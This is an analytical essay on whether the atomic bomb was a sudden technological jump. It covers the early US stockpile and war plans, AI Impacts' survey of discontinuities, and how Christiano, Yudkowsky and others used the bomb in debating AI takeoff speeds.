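The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from NRDC, an American environmental group, gives higher numbers, with 32 bombs for 1947, 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949. These are consistent with the official counts because they are for later in the year, the end of December. Each is the average of two successive official counts, rounded up where necessary, so NRDC probably just interpolated between them.

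Two years into the monopoly, the United States had 13 bombs, which supports Christiano's doubt about a two-year lead. Even that number overstates the stockpile, which in the spring of 1947 probably consisted of parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) describes Truman looking "grim and gray" when he learned the state of the stockpile that year. Military planners thought it would take about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union.

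In November 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian successor to the Manhattan Project, told the Joint Chiefs of Staff to expect about 400 bombs in three years, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eleven*. The official count reached 438 in 1951. By the planners' estimate, the United States had enough bombs about two years after it lost the monopoly.

### Aircraft, crews and assembly teams

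A B-29 could carry an atomic bomb only after mechanics had rebuilt its bomb bay. The Air Force's Strategic Air Command, which would carry out any atomic attack, had 23 of these modified aircraft in early 1947 and 35 in mid-1948. At the start of 1948 it had six trained crews. Preparing one bomb took a team of 39 people two days, and when the crisis over Berlin began that March, the only such team was in the Pacific for a series of tests. An atomic attack would have taken weeks to organize.

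The crews were also badly trained. The aviator Charles Lindbergh flew with them for ten weeks in 1948 and reported that their average pilot was less skilled than an airline pilot. The Air Force dismissed the commander that September and put Curtis LeMay in charge. By January 1949 the Air Force had more than 120 modified bombers.

One commenter under Christiano's post doubted that the United States could have dropped even a single bomb on the Soviet Union, since the B-29 was slow compared with the new jet fighters. American officers were more optimistic. Trials with a British jet suggested that a fighter would get one pass at a B-29 in good weather and none in bad. In early 1950 a technical group advising the Joint Chiefs estimated that 70 to 85% of the attacking aircraft would get through and hit their targets, but that losses might reach 30 to 50%. The group admitted it knew little about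 Soviet air defences. If its estimates are roughly right, the fighters could not have stopped a first wave, but the bomber force would not have survived many more.

### The Harmon report

Six officers, two from each service, under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon, made the most careful estimate from the time of what such an attack would have achieved. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) examined the then-current war plan, Trojan, which called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days.

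The Harmon Report of 1949 estimated that the planned atomic attack on the Soviet Union would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. Oil refining would be among the worst-hit industries, though the Soviet Union could eventually repair the damage. The report concluded that the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and that it would make most of the population more willing to fight. Soviet armies could still advance rapidly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, until shortages of fuel and equipment slowed them.

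These results assume that every bomb reached its target, because the officers were instructed to leave out the chances of delivery. Harmon and colleagues also assumed that half the bombs would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. The forecast is about 20,000 deaths per bomb, far below the average of about 110,000 in Japan, probably because the planners were aiming at industry and allotted several bombs to the largest cities. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and still won, so it is easy to believe that it would have fought on.

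Still, the officers called the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to Soviet war production, and said the advantages of using it early would be "transcending". Their estimate became part of a budget dispute between the Air Force and the Navy. The Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, protested that the officers had understated how hard it would be to recover from so much damage in so short a time, while the Navy's chief was delighted. A study for the Joint Chiefs in December 1948 had been much more optimistic, estimating the industrial loss at over 50% and predicting that strikes on oil would practically destroy the Soviet ability to attack.

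The planners sided with Harmon. The next war plan, which the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949, assumed that the Allies would lose most of Western Europe, bomb the Soviet Union from a distance and then fight their way back, much as they had fought Germany from 1942 to 1945. Holloway finds that in the first five years after the war, neither American nor Soviet planners thought the bomb could win a world war by itself.

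For most of the monopoly, the United States had too few bombs to carry out even Trojan. If the stockpile grew steadily between the 1948 and 1949 counts, it reached the 133 bombs the plan required in about March 1949, less than six months before the Soviet test.

### Whether the shortage was a choice

Several commenters under Christiano's post used figures like these to argue that the monopoly was never decisive. One said the United States had barely a dozen bombs in 1948, most of them unusable. The official count for 1948 is 50, so that description fits 1947 better, but the general point holds.

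Another commenter replied that the stockpile was small because the United States had decided not to exploit its lead. A government that meant to use the bomb would have kept production at its wartime pace, looked after its weapons and won control of the air first. It would only have needed to make the Soviet government surrender, not to destroy the Soviet Union, and a dozen well-maintained bombs on the capital and the main centres of war production might have been enough.

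There is good evidence that the United States could have done much more. *Atomic Cowboys* (2026) reports that the planned military budget for 1946 fell from $70 billion to $49 billion, with only $15 billion planned for the following year. Modifying a B-29 cost $32,500, so modifying a hundred would have cost about an eighth as much as one bomb at Sweeney's price. When relations with the Soviet Union worsened, annual production rose from 4 bombs to 43 and then to 123. Four years at that last rate would have produced nearly 500 bombs by the middle of 1949, more than the planners said they needed. This is an upper limit, because the faster production partly depended on better designs that Los Alamos tested only in 1948.

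The small American stockpile was only partly a deliberate choice. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces tried to work out how many bombs the country needed. Norstad sent the study to Groves, who replied that the number was too high because each bomb would destroy a wider area than the study assumed (Norstad 1945, *Atomic Bomb Production*). After that, secrecy kept the facts from most of the people who might have made a decision. In January 1946 planners proposed dropping 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities, when the United States had at most nine. By March 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission had approved 124 security clearances and had more than 3,200 waiting, which delayed the mechanics who were supposed to modify the bombers. For a time, technical problems also seemed likely to partly shut down plutonium production at Hanford.

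The claim that a dozen bombs would have been enough is much weaker, since Harmon's committee did not expect 133 bombs to make the Soviet Union surrender. The commenter was imagining an earlier war, starting in 1945, when American forces were still mobilized and the Soviet Union was exhausted and short of aircraft. Those conditions would have favoured the United States more, but it had only two bombs at the time.

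Nobody knew how long the lead would last, and this mattered because a government that expects to be ahead for a decade has little reason to hurry. A commenter recalled that some American planners had expected the Soviet Union to need 10 to 20 years to build a bomb, and Holloway notes that the first Soviet test came several years before the CIA thought it probable.

The mathematician John von Neumann advocated a preventive attack on the Soviet Union before it had its own bomb, and a commenter cited him in support of the view that the United States could have stopped the Soviet programme. Bombing the programme would have been difficult because its sites were secret and scattered. Cutting off its uranium would not have stopped it for long. Britain and the United States controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, but Ord points out that low-grade ore is too common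 for anyone to control. Uranium captured in Germany also brought the first Soviet plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

The claim about a four-year lead is therefore plausible only for a country that had set out in 1945 to fight such a war, and even then it is uncertain. The United States did not actually have a decisive advantage in 1949.

### Four years' lead in tanks

Christiano also claimed that the lead was unusually short. One commenter objected that four years of progress in almost any important weapon would have decided the Second World War if one side had simply been given it. That side's fighters would have controlled the air, for example, or its tanks would have been almost invulnerable.

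This is a fair point about a period when weapons were improving very fast. But in the example, one side has large numbers of better tanks in the middle of a war. Under the same conditions, a few hundred atomic bombs in 1945 would probably have been decisive too. The actual lead began with a couple of bombs and a factory system that was about to slow down. So the comparison shows that a four-year lead in the bomb was less special than Christiano thought, but it doesn't show that the bomb was just another weapon.

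### One aircraft, one city

The bomb differed from earlier weapons in how much a single flight could do. A commenter suggested comparing weapons by the time they take to destroy a target instead of by dollars per ton, because each atomic attack was a single mission, whereas the firebombing of Japan took a whole campaign. The air attacks on Japan lasted nine months. Trojan allowed about 30 days for 70 cities, or roughly ten hours per city.

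Even if an atomic bomb was no cheaper than TNT per ton of explosive force, it could do in a single flight what no planeload of TNT could. This was a real jump, and the United States had made it by August 1945. Gaining power over another large country also required a stockpile and a government prepared to use it. The size of the stockpile depended on how fast the factories worked and how long the American lead lasted.

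Truman was reluctant to use the bomb again, and Stalin acted as if he knew it. In June 1948, while the United States still had its monopoly, the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin. Truman sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, but none could carry an atomic bomb, and he refused to hand the bombs over to the Air Force. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949.

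Holloway describes Stalin's policy as deliberately stubborn. Stalin expected the Americans to use the bomb to pressure him, so he avoided concessions that might look like weakness. In Holloway's view, the bomb made him more careful about starting a war but also harder to bargain with. The bomb's clearest benefit to the United States was the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe, as it did in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949.

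## How often other technologies have jumped

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts studied how often technologies jump as the atomic bomb did. It gathered suggestions, partly by offering a bounty, and examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large robust discontinuity, a clear break worth at least 100 years of earlier progress. The researchers counted 14 such jumps but traced them to only ten events, because one event can affect several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, for example, broke the trend in three records for height. On average, large robust jumps accounted for only 14% of a trend's total progress, even though the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to jump.

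Some famous inventions produced no jump. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but the decline was never more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. Doctors already had an effective drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet".

### What drove the other large jumps

Until 1858 every message between Europe and North America went by ship, and the fastest ships took over a week. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in the speed of a short message, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*. That cable failed within weeks, and the second, in 1866, was another 1,335 years ahead. Telegraphs already worked on land, so the remaining obstacle was getting a cable across the ocean. Grace suspects that the persistence of one man, Cyrus Field, who led all five attempts, may have brought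 the date forward by years.

The first intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7 of 1957, was about 500 years ahead in the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic. Rockets had been improving for years, but a slow rocket cannot cross an ocean at all. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the shortest crossing, about 2,600 kilometres, requires a speed over the ground of:

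√(9.8 × 2,600,000 ÷ 2) ≈ 3,600 metres per second ≈ 7,000 knots

The fastest aircraft to cross the Atlantic by 1945 had averaged 288 knots, so the first missile to cross was bound to beat that record by a wide margin. Grace points out that anyone watching rockets improve could have predicted this. Aeroplanes had made a similar jump in 1919. They had been getting faster since 1903, and by the time one could cross nonstop, it was four times as fast as the best ocean liner.

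The superconductor of 1987 is closer to the bomb because, as with fission, a surprise in basic physics opened up a new class of possibilities. Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and physicists understood their theory to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin, or 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit, and a year later a related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, passed 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the earlier trend.

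Other jumps depended more on what somebody was willing to pay for. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds, and it lost money for years. The German army's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. But it was inaccurate, and its shells carried little explosive. Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time and nobody had thought it worth building.

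### Features, performance and value

Jumps were much more common in some kinds of measure than in others. The researchers used "feature" for a measure of something desirable but not the main point, such as the size of a ship. A performance proxy comes close to the main point, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. A value proxy also accounts for cost, such as the real price of books. The table includes jumps from unclear trends as well as robust ones.

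| Kind of measure | Trends | With a jump of at least 10 years | With a jump of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Eleven of the 22 product trends had a large jump, and all eleven were features. If the kind of measure made no difference, that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the trends are not independent. For example, four of the 38 are different records for the height of structures.

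Explosive power per kilogram is a feature by these definitions, while AI Impacts gives the cost-effectiveness of explosives as an example of a value proxy. The bomb therefore fits the pattern, because the feature jumped enormously and there was no clear jump in value. But the survey is weak evidence for the pattern. Only three of the 38 trends were value proxies, and although none of them jumped, three trends picked at random from the survey would all lack a jump about 10% of the time. Grace adds that the value proxies were especially hard to measure, so the researchers may have missed jumps in them.

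The bomb is also one of the three, so there are only two others to compare it with. One of them, the price of books, fell sharply after the invention of printing. The researchers did not count this as a clear jump because the price had fallen by about as much not long before, when paper replaced parchment. So the survey gives some support to Christiano's expectation of steady progress in whatever people work hard to improve, but almost all of that support comes from the measures of performance, not value.

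Progress in performance can still be uneven. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tracked 25 technologies in six markets by the quality that mattered most to buyers, such as the resolution of printers. The best product on sale often stayed the same for years and then improved in a step. A model of steps and waits predicted later progress better than the usual smooth curves. But the researchers counted any improvement as a step, however small. Steps were also smaller, and waits longer, when more technologies competed in a market.

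### Jumps and changes of pace

Fifteen of the 38 trends in AI Impacts' survey had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the 1987 ceramic superconductor, up from 0.41 before it. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking, but if the link is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming.

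Part of the link is arithmetic. Suppose a record has been rising by 1 unit a year, the pace changes to 10 units a year, and the next data point comes 12 years later. The record is now 120 units higher, a gain that would have taken 120 years at the old pace, so it arrives 108 years early. That counts as a large discontinuity, although the technology improved steadily. With data for every year, a graph of the same history would show a change in slope instead of a jump.

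AI progress has recently had a bend of this kind. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two separate straight lines predicted those three measures better than any single curve the researchers tried. The acceleration apparently came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

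### Fifty technologies from a list

AI Impacts' frequencies are upper bounds because of how the researchers found their cases. People suggest a technology for such a survey when they have heard that it jumped, so jumps will be more common among the suggestions than among technologies in general. A smaller bias works in the other direction, because the researchers covered only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps in the rest.

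In *Techprior database broad vs specific categories* (2020), the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection by starting from a list compiled without jumps in mind. He went through 50 technologies whose histories Wikipedia lists, including glass, hearing aids and the roller coaster. He judged that 12 of them (24%) had plausibly had a big discontinuity, including nuclear weapons, aviation, printing and radar.

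These are one person's judgments after some quick reading, and the reasons are sometimes thin. For radar, the only reason given is that development was extremely fast during the war. But the method can identify jumps for which nobody has a good series of numbers. Aluminium is on the list because new processes made it cheap in the 1880s, and the car because Ford sped up production. If Sempere is right about these, sudden gains in something close to value happen, and AI Impacts' sample of three value trends was too small to include one.

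Sempere guessed that a third of his 12 cases would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be four technologies in 50, or 8%. The guess is reasonable, since AI Impacts' survey covered eight of the same technologies and found large robust jumps in three. The 8% rate is a quarter of the survey's 32%, which gives a rough idea of how much selection matters. Even 8% may be too high for any single trend, because each technology on Sempere's list has many qualities that could have jumped.

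### Whether the patterns depend on the measure

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), Rick Korzekwa, one of the survey's main researchers, later proposed four patterns that major advances have in common. The first version of a new technology is almost always of little practical use, but the technology then improves very quickly. Lesser-known advances usually come shortly before the first version, and experts disagree about what will work until somebody succeeds. Korzekwa drew mostly on technologies from the survey, so his sample has the same bias, and he thought there was a 50% chance that at least one pattern is mostly wrong.

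The first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication, and the first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. Korzekwa calls the atomic bomb the clearest exception he knows to this pattern of weak first versions, and attributes it to the Manhattan Project's haste, secrecy and shortage of material.

Some readers objected to this explanation, arguing that the physics of fission made the bomb powerful whatever its builders did. Korzekwa answered that the laser's physical advantage over other lights was at least as great, yet the first laser was hardly useful. The laser's inventors could cheaply build another, while the Hiroshima bomb contained about a billion dollars' worth of uranium. His comparison shows that a large physical advantage need not produce a useful first version, but not that a weak atomic bomb would have been worth testing if uranium had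 been cheap.

One critic rejected the whole approach because analysts who choose the technology, the measure and the time window afterwards can make any history look smooth. In the critic's view, this is how people came to measure the bomb by the cost of explosives. Nobody could have predicted the power of nuclear weapons from trends in explosives, but a physicist could have learned it by comparing the masses of atoms.

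The survey itself contains evidence for the first part of this objection. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve that fits the earlier ships better. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that rate, a message of 1,400 words would have taken nine and a half days, about as long as by ship, so the cable was a large jump in speed only for short messages.

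But the freedom to choose a measure makes jumps as easy to find as smooth trends. The best protection is to choose the measure before looking at the data, and to base the choice on the question being asked. Cost meets that standard for explosives because buyers care about it. Physicists knew how much energy the nucleus held, but until 1939 it was unclear whether anyone could release it.

### A rough prior for AI

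The survey's frequencies can be turned into a starting estimate for AI. Take a single measure of AI progress and ask how likely it is to have a large robust jump in the next ten years. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 such jumps per trend per year, which gives:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰ ≈ 1%

Other ways of counting give different answers. Excluding printing, the first big jump in Sempere's data came on average 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 for technologies that began earlier. This is a rate of about 1.1% a year for technologies that jump at all.

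| Comparison class | Rate of jumps | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, all years of all trends together | 0.02% a year | 0.2% |
| AI Impacts, average of the trends | 0.1% a year | 1% |
| AI Impacts, only trends that have jumped | 0.2% a year | 2% |
| Sempere, the third of big jumps assumed to be robust | 1.1% a year in 8% of technologies | 0.9% |
| Sempere, all big jumps | 1.1% a year in 24% of technologies | 2.6% |
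| AI Impacts, counted per data point, with 20 new points in ten years | 1.4% per point | 25% |

The top row is so low because most of the years it counts come from ancient records, which span thousands of years but have few data points. The bottom row is high because it counts new data points instead of years, and AI produces them quickly. It is hard to say which unit is better. More attempts give more chances of a lucky breakthrough, but when records come every few months, each has less time to improve greatly on the last.

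Sempere also estimated the chance of a large robust jump in AI. He raised the chance that AI would ever have one to about 30% and, if it would, put the chance at 2% a year. Together these give a chance of 5 to 6% over a decade. He said he had not reached these numbers in a principled way. Neither of the survey's AI trends, chess and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years' progress, but two trends are too few to support an estimate.

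A bigger difficulty is that AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress, and AI moves too fast for that scale. If a measure doubles every year, a model would have to be about a thousand times better than expected to be ten years ahead of the trend, and about 10³⁰ times better to be 100 years ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released in 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend in tests of hacking ability. This was a major advance in practice, but the survey would not have recorded it. A 1% chance of a large robust jump is therefore no reason to think that dangerous jumps in AI are rare.

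The kind of measure probably matters more than any of these percentages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how AI models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, while overall performance was improving steadily. A single dangerous ability is closer to the survey's features, where large jumps were common over long histories. AI's total economic effect is closer to the survey's measures of performance and value. The survey found no large jumps in products' performance, and it had only three measures of value.

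## How each side of the takeoff debate used the bomb

The argument over whether AI will arrive suddenly or gradually predates all of these surveys. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to arrive like the Industrial Revolution, through decades of inventions that each helped people make the next one. Ten years later Christiano took up the gradual side with his own argument, and the atomic bomb was a difficult case for it.

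### Christiano's exemption for the bomb

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that it is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Slightly weaker AI would therefore come first, and it would already bring almost as much economic growth and military power as the final version.

The essay applies this to money, in a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano reproduce in the transcript of their 2021 debate. If someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone else could have raised half as much, trained an AI that merely transforms the world, and made enormous profits for six months. Similarly, a military rival could have spent less earlier, gained a large advantage, and used it to seize the more ambitious project.

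In wartime nuclear research, by contrast, the governments that spent less than the United States had no atomic weapons by the end of the war, not even weaker ones.

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, posted the same year, Christiano conceded that the arguments for a nuclear discontinuity were "much stronger than any other technology". He wrote that stored energy comes in only a few kinds, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear, that war depends heavily on how much energy fits into a given weight, and that a chain reaction makes it hard to build a bomb that is worse in any way except price. He concluded that the gradual view implies no strong prediction about the bomb.

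The theory can fairly exempt the bomb, its best-known counterexample, because somebody could have checked all three reasons in 1939, before anyone knew whether a bomb would work. Physicists knew how much energy the nucleus held, air forces knew what a bomber could carry, and Perrin estimated a critical mass that May. Christiano also named nuclear power as a case the exemption doesn't cover. It draws on the same source of energy, but he didn't think it had been a major discontinuity. This makes sense, because fuel weight matters less for a power station, which can take fuel by the trainload, than for a bomber.

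If the gradual view made no strong prediction about the bomb, then the bomb can't count as evidence for it either. Christiano's post opens with evidence that early atomic bombs cost about as much as ordinary explosives for the same energy. On his own account, this doesn't support gradual progress, though a reader could easily think it does. He would have had the same excuse if the bombs had been a hundred times cheaper.

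If physics explains why the bomb was an exception to gradual progress, a long list of gradual technologies isn't enough to show that AI will be gradual too. Christiano also has to consider whether AI has features that could cause a similar jump. He spends much of his essay on candidates such as a missing key insight, a threshold of generality and self-improvement, and finds none of them convincing.

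### Yudkowsky's list of examples

Christiano had asked believers in a sudden takeoff for examples from history. Yudkowsky gave some on 14 September 2021, in the running commentary that opens their transcript. He listed humans and chimpanzees, fission weapons, the Go program AlphaGo, the Wright brothers, and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. His entry for fission weapons was only two words and a question mark. He listed humans and chimpanzees a second time because he thought that example especially important.

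Yudkowsky argued that in all these cases a forerunner could contain 95% of the technology and have less than 10% of the effect. No earlier company had nearly all of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value, and no cryptocurrency did a tenth of Bitcoin's business a year before Bitcoin. He made the same point with Fermi's almost critical reactor. Some of the cases are weaker than they sound. The Wright brothers, for example, had flown gliders before they added an engine, although he was right that their prototypes were not machines that flew 80% slower.

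Yudkowsky's main complaint was that Christiano's essay took smooth progress as the default and then found some reason to set aside every exception. He parodied its attitude as "All the non-smooth outputs are not in the right reference class." A reference class is the set of past cases with which someone compares a new one. Yudkowsky imagined an opposite essay that would take a sudden takeoff as the default and look for flaws in each argument for a gradual one.

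Christiano seems to need only two excuses, which weakens the complaint. It would be serious if he needed a new one for every important technology. He explains the bomb by its physics, and humans by the fact that evolution wasn't trying to produce what we consider useful, so usefulness could rise sharply once evolution happened on it. Alexander compares this to a company that forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales leap when it finally does because nobody had been trying to sell anything. AI Impacts' survey also gives Christiano some support, since none of its six measures of product performance had a large jump, but six is a small sample on which to base a default.

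### "The outer limit of what looks plausible"

A week later, in a discussion with colleagues on 21 September, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the bomb directly. Christiano said he expected AI to develop like early computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels "or basically anything else", and that Yudkowsky expected it to develop like nuclear weapons. He then tried to restate this as Yudkowsky would, saying that AI will be like technologies in general, that this means a sudden takeoff, and that people think otherwise only because of an odd choice of trend. Christiano considered the bomb "the outer limit of what looks plausible", a case where someone can spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage. That is nearly four times what the Manhattan Project cost in 2014 dollars.

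Christiano asked for any other technology with an impact as abrupt as the one Yudkowsky was predicting. Yudkowsky offered the Wright Flyer and the bomb as examples, then asked whether Christiano would care to "write off the atomic bomb too". He said the bomb arguably hadn't changed the outcome of the war, and that Japan had surrendered to a bluff, since the United States could not really drop one every week. He added that somebody could surely draw a graph on which nuclear weapons look like business as usual, especially if they divided the destruction by the industry's total spending.

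Yudkowsky meant this as mockery, but such comparisons exist, and Christiano had compared the bombs with firebombing on that basis. Christiano had also told Yudkowsky the week before that it surprises him when research yields something worth far more than it cost. The bomb is not surprising by that standard, because by August 1945 the United States had spent more than forty times as much on it as a conventional raid with the same effect as the Hiroshima bomb would have cost. This comparison leaves out any value the threat of further bombs had.

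Christiano thought the bomb came closer than almost any other technology to the kind of jump Yudkowsky expected from AI, though it still fell well short. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project had taken years and tens of billions of dollars, and that it took a few more years and a few more tens of billions before the bomb was a significant improvement in destruction per dollar. He used these figures to show how much time and money lay between the first success and a clear advantage, a stage Yudkowsky expected AI to skip.

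### Innovations and industries

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky suggested, and Christiano agreed, that they really disagreed about whether AI with general abilities would be an innovation or the product of a whole industry. An innovation here is a new idea that a few people can carry out with far less effort than others have already put into the problem. In an industry, many groups work on the same thing, and their small improvements add up to progress.

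Industries progress smoothly partly for a statistical reason. If n teams contribute equally and independently, the unevenness of their combined progress, relative to its size, shrinks with the square root of n:

relative unevenness = unevenness of one team ÷ √n

The researcher Carl Shulman appealed to the law of large numbers in a conversation that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued over the following days. If one team's yearly progress typically varies by 100%, the combined progress of 100 teams varies by 10%, and that of 10,000 teams by 1%. Shulman thought that ideas in past technologies, including computer science, had been small and numerous enough for this averaging to work fairly well. He therefore thought an enormous leap in algorithms just when AI begins to speed up AI research would be a "separate, additional miracle". The averaging fails if one contribution is far larger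 than all the others together, as fission was among explosives. Shulman argued that such contributions are rare, but the arithmetic doesn't rule them out.

Christiano thought innovations rarely matter right away because they start small. He said the Wright Flyer had to become much better before it was important, which was closely connected with why so few people had worked on flying machines. As a technology improves and the stakes grow, it attracts more money and people, and by the time it has a large effect it is an industry. He thought deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was already a typical industry.

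Cotra pointed out that both men could accept this history of flight and still place AI at different points in it. For Yudkowsky, the first flight at Kitty Hawk in 1903 corresponds to the arrival of general AI, which is still to come. For Christiano, it corresponds to something like AlexNet, a program whose success at recognizing images in 2012 started the boom in deep learning. AI companies' current work then corresponds to the decades of work that led to airliners. Christiano would expect smooth progress in the cost of travelling a mile, because many people work hard to reduce it, but not in the height of a flight when almost nobody was trying to fly.

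The bomb fits this scheme awkwardly. One could compare Fermi's reactor to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk. The reactor produced almost no power, an enormous industry grew up, and a working weapon followed in just over two and a half years. That is the order of events Christiano describes, only much faster. But despite its size, the industry made no weaker weapons along the way that it could gradually improve, because less than a critical mass would not explode. Large industries progress smoothly only if their half-finished products are already useful. Christiano's argument requires this to be true of AI, and having many people work on AI doesn't guarantee it.

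### Early humans as the model of a threshold

Yudkowsky did not base his argument on the bomb. He told Christiano that he expected AI to be different from earlier technologies, and that he would not be so much more worried about it if it were just like nuclear weapons. Within days he went further and said that atomic weapons and the lengths of bridges had nothing to do with the question. He had discussed them partly in the hope of understanding how his opponents reasoned. Christiano was happy to hear that Yudkowsky thought AI would be unlike anything before it, but complained that this view came with no predictions for the next few years.

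Yudkowsky's argument rests on the example of the human brain. Evolution shaped it for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet it can also design a nuclear plant. He infers that some small changes to a mind's design can add a huge range of abilities. He also thought that Christiano's method would have failed to foresee what humans could do, because someone applying it 20,000 years ago would have noted that handaxes fell far short of livers and wasp stings.

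Christiano thought such an observer would have done better. Brains had been growing for millions of years by then and human culture had been changing for hundreds of thousands, so anyone who tracked either would have seen it speeding up. He guessed that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size. Yudkowsky objected that elephant brains are three or four times as heavy as ours. Christiano and Cotra answered that elephant brains seem to have far fewer connections between neurons.

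Cotra then pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued for better brain design somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not yet for a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky replied that his view did not require one there in the same way, though he still expected evolution to have made many changes to brain circuits in that period. This weakens the example, because a sudden takeoff needs the decisive improvement to come late and take effect fast. An improvement that evolution spread over tens of millions of years would be a poor model for that.

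Christiano proposed a way to make the question of thresholds precise. For any AI, one can ask how long it would take to improve itself, without human help, until it was vastly more capable. Both men agreed that an AI that could do this in two years would come before one that could do it in two hours. Christiano guessed that the time required halves every year. Two years is 8,760 times as long as two hours, so the number of halvings between them is:

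log₂(8,760) ≈ 13

By his guess, the two-hour AI would arrive about 13 years after the two-year AI, which would have finished long before then. Yudkowsky doubted the graph would look like that, and Cotra suggested he expected the time to drop straight from infinity to something short. Critical mass works the same way, because a lump of uranium that is too small will not explode however long one waits.

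### A bomb described in 1800

More people joined the argument in a conversation that MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, dates from 23 September to 2 October. Christiano, Ngo and colleagues published it that December. Rob Bensinger, who sided with Yudkowsky, based a thought experiment on the bomb. An alien tells you in 1800 that entirely new physics will let people build bombs able to destroy at least a city, and you have to estimate how likely it is that such a bomb would destroy the whole Earth.

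Bensinger argued that past records for ships and buildings would be almost no help in predicting the bomb's effect, because that depends on how the bomb works. He said the effect of the first general AI likewise depends on how general intelligence works, not on how little the first telescope or steam engine changed the world. Once you know what kind of technology you are dealing with, he said, a base rate for all technologies is irrelevant, and using one is like standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

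Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of this for the bomb. If one technology in twenty had made a jump of the relevant kind, he would start with a 5% probability and raise it on hearing that the bomb used entirely new physics. For AI he started from the same 5% but saw no comparable detail that would justify raising it. He illustrated the effect of such details with the claim that a woman called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. He would put the probability below 10% if he knew nothing else about her, but would raise it a lot if he learned that she runs a haunted house every Halloween.

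By Bayes' rule, such a detail could raise a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) to 50% only if it were 19 times as common among technologies that jump as among those that don't. To raise the chance to 90%, the confidence that Bensinger loosely attributed to Yudkowsky, it would have to be 171 times as common. Starting from Sempere's 24% would cut these factors to about 3 and 29, but his figure is too high for a jump at one particular moment because it covers jumps at any time in a technology's history.

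The history of the bomb supports Bensinger on what to study. The British MAUD committee worked from physics, and its forecast of the yield was too low by a factor of only about four. Anyone who had extended the trend in explosives to a bomb of that weight would have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. But the committee had a theory of the chain reaction and measurements to put into it. Nobody has an equivalent for intelligence yet, so nobody can follow Bensinger's advice and calculate the answer. Without that calculation, Shah's 5% is a reasonable starting estimate, but anything more specific should quickly replace it.

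Bensinger pointed to humans, a general intelligence that has already taken over the world once, and did not claim that AI needs new physics. Shah doubted that a brain is a different kind of thing from the neural networks engineers already build. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky, said the difference would lie in missing insights. He said Christiano thinks AI researchers already have nearly all the basic insights and only need to scale them up painstakingly, while Yudkowsky thinks large ones are still missing and progress will be fast once somebody finds them. A missing insight of that size would play the role in AI that fission played in the bomb.

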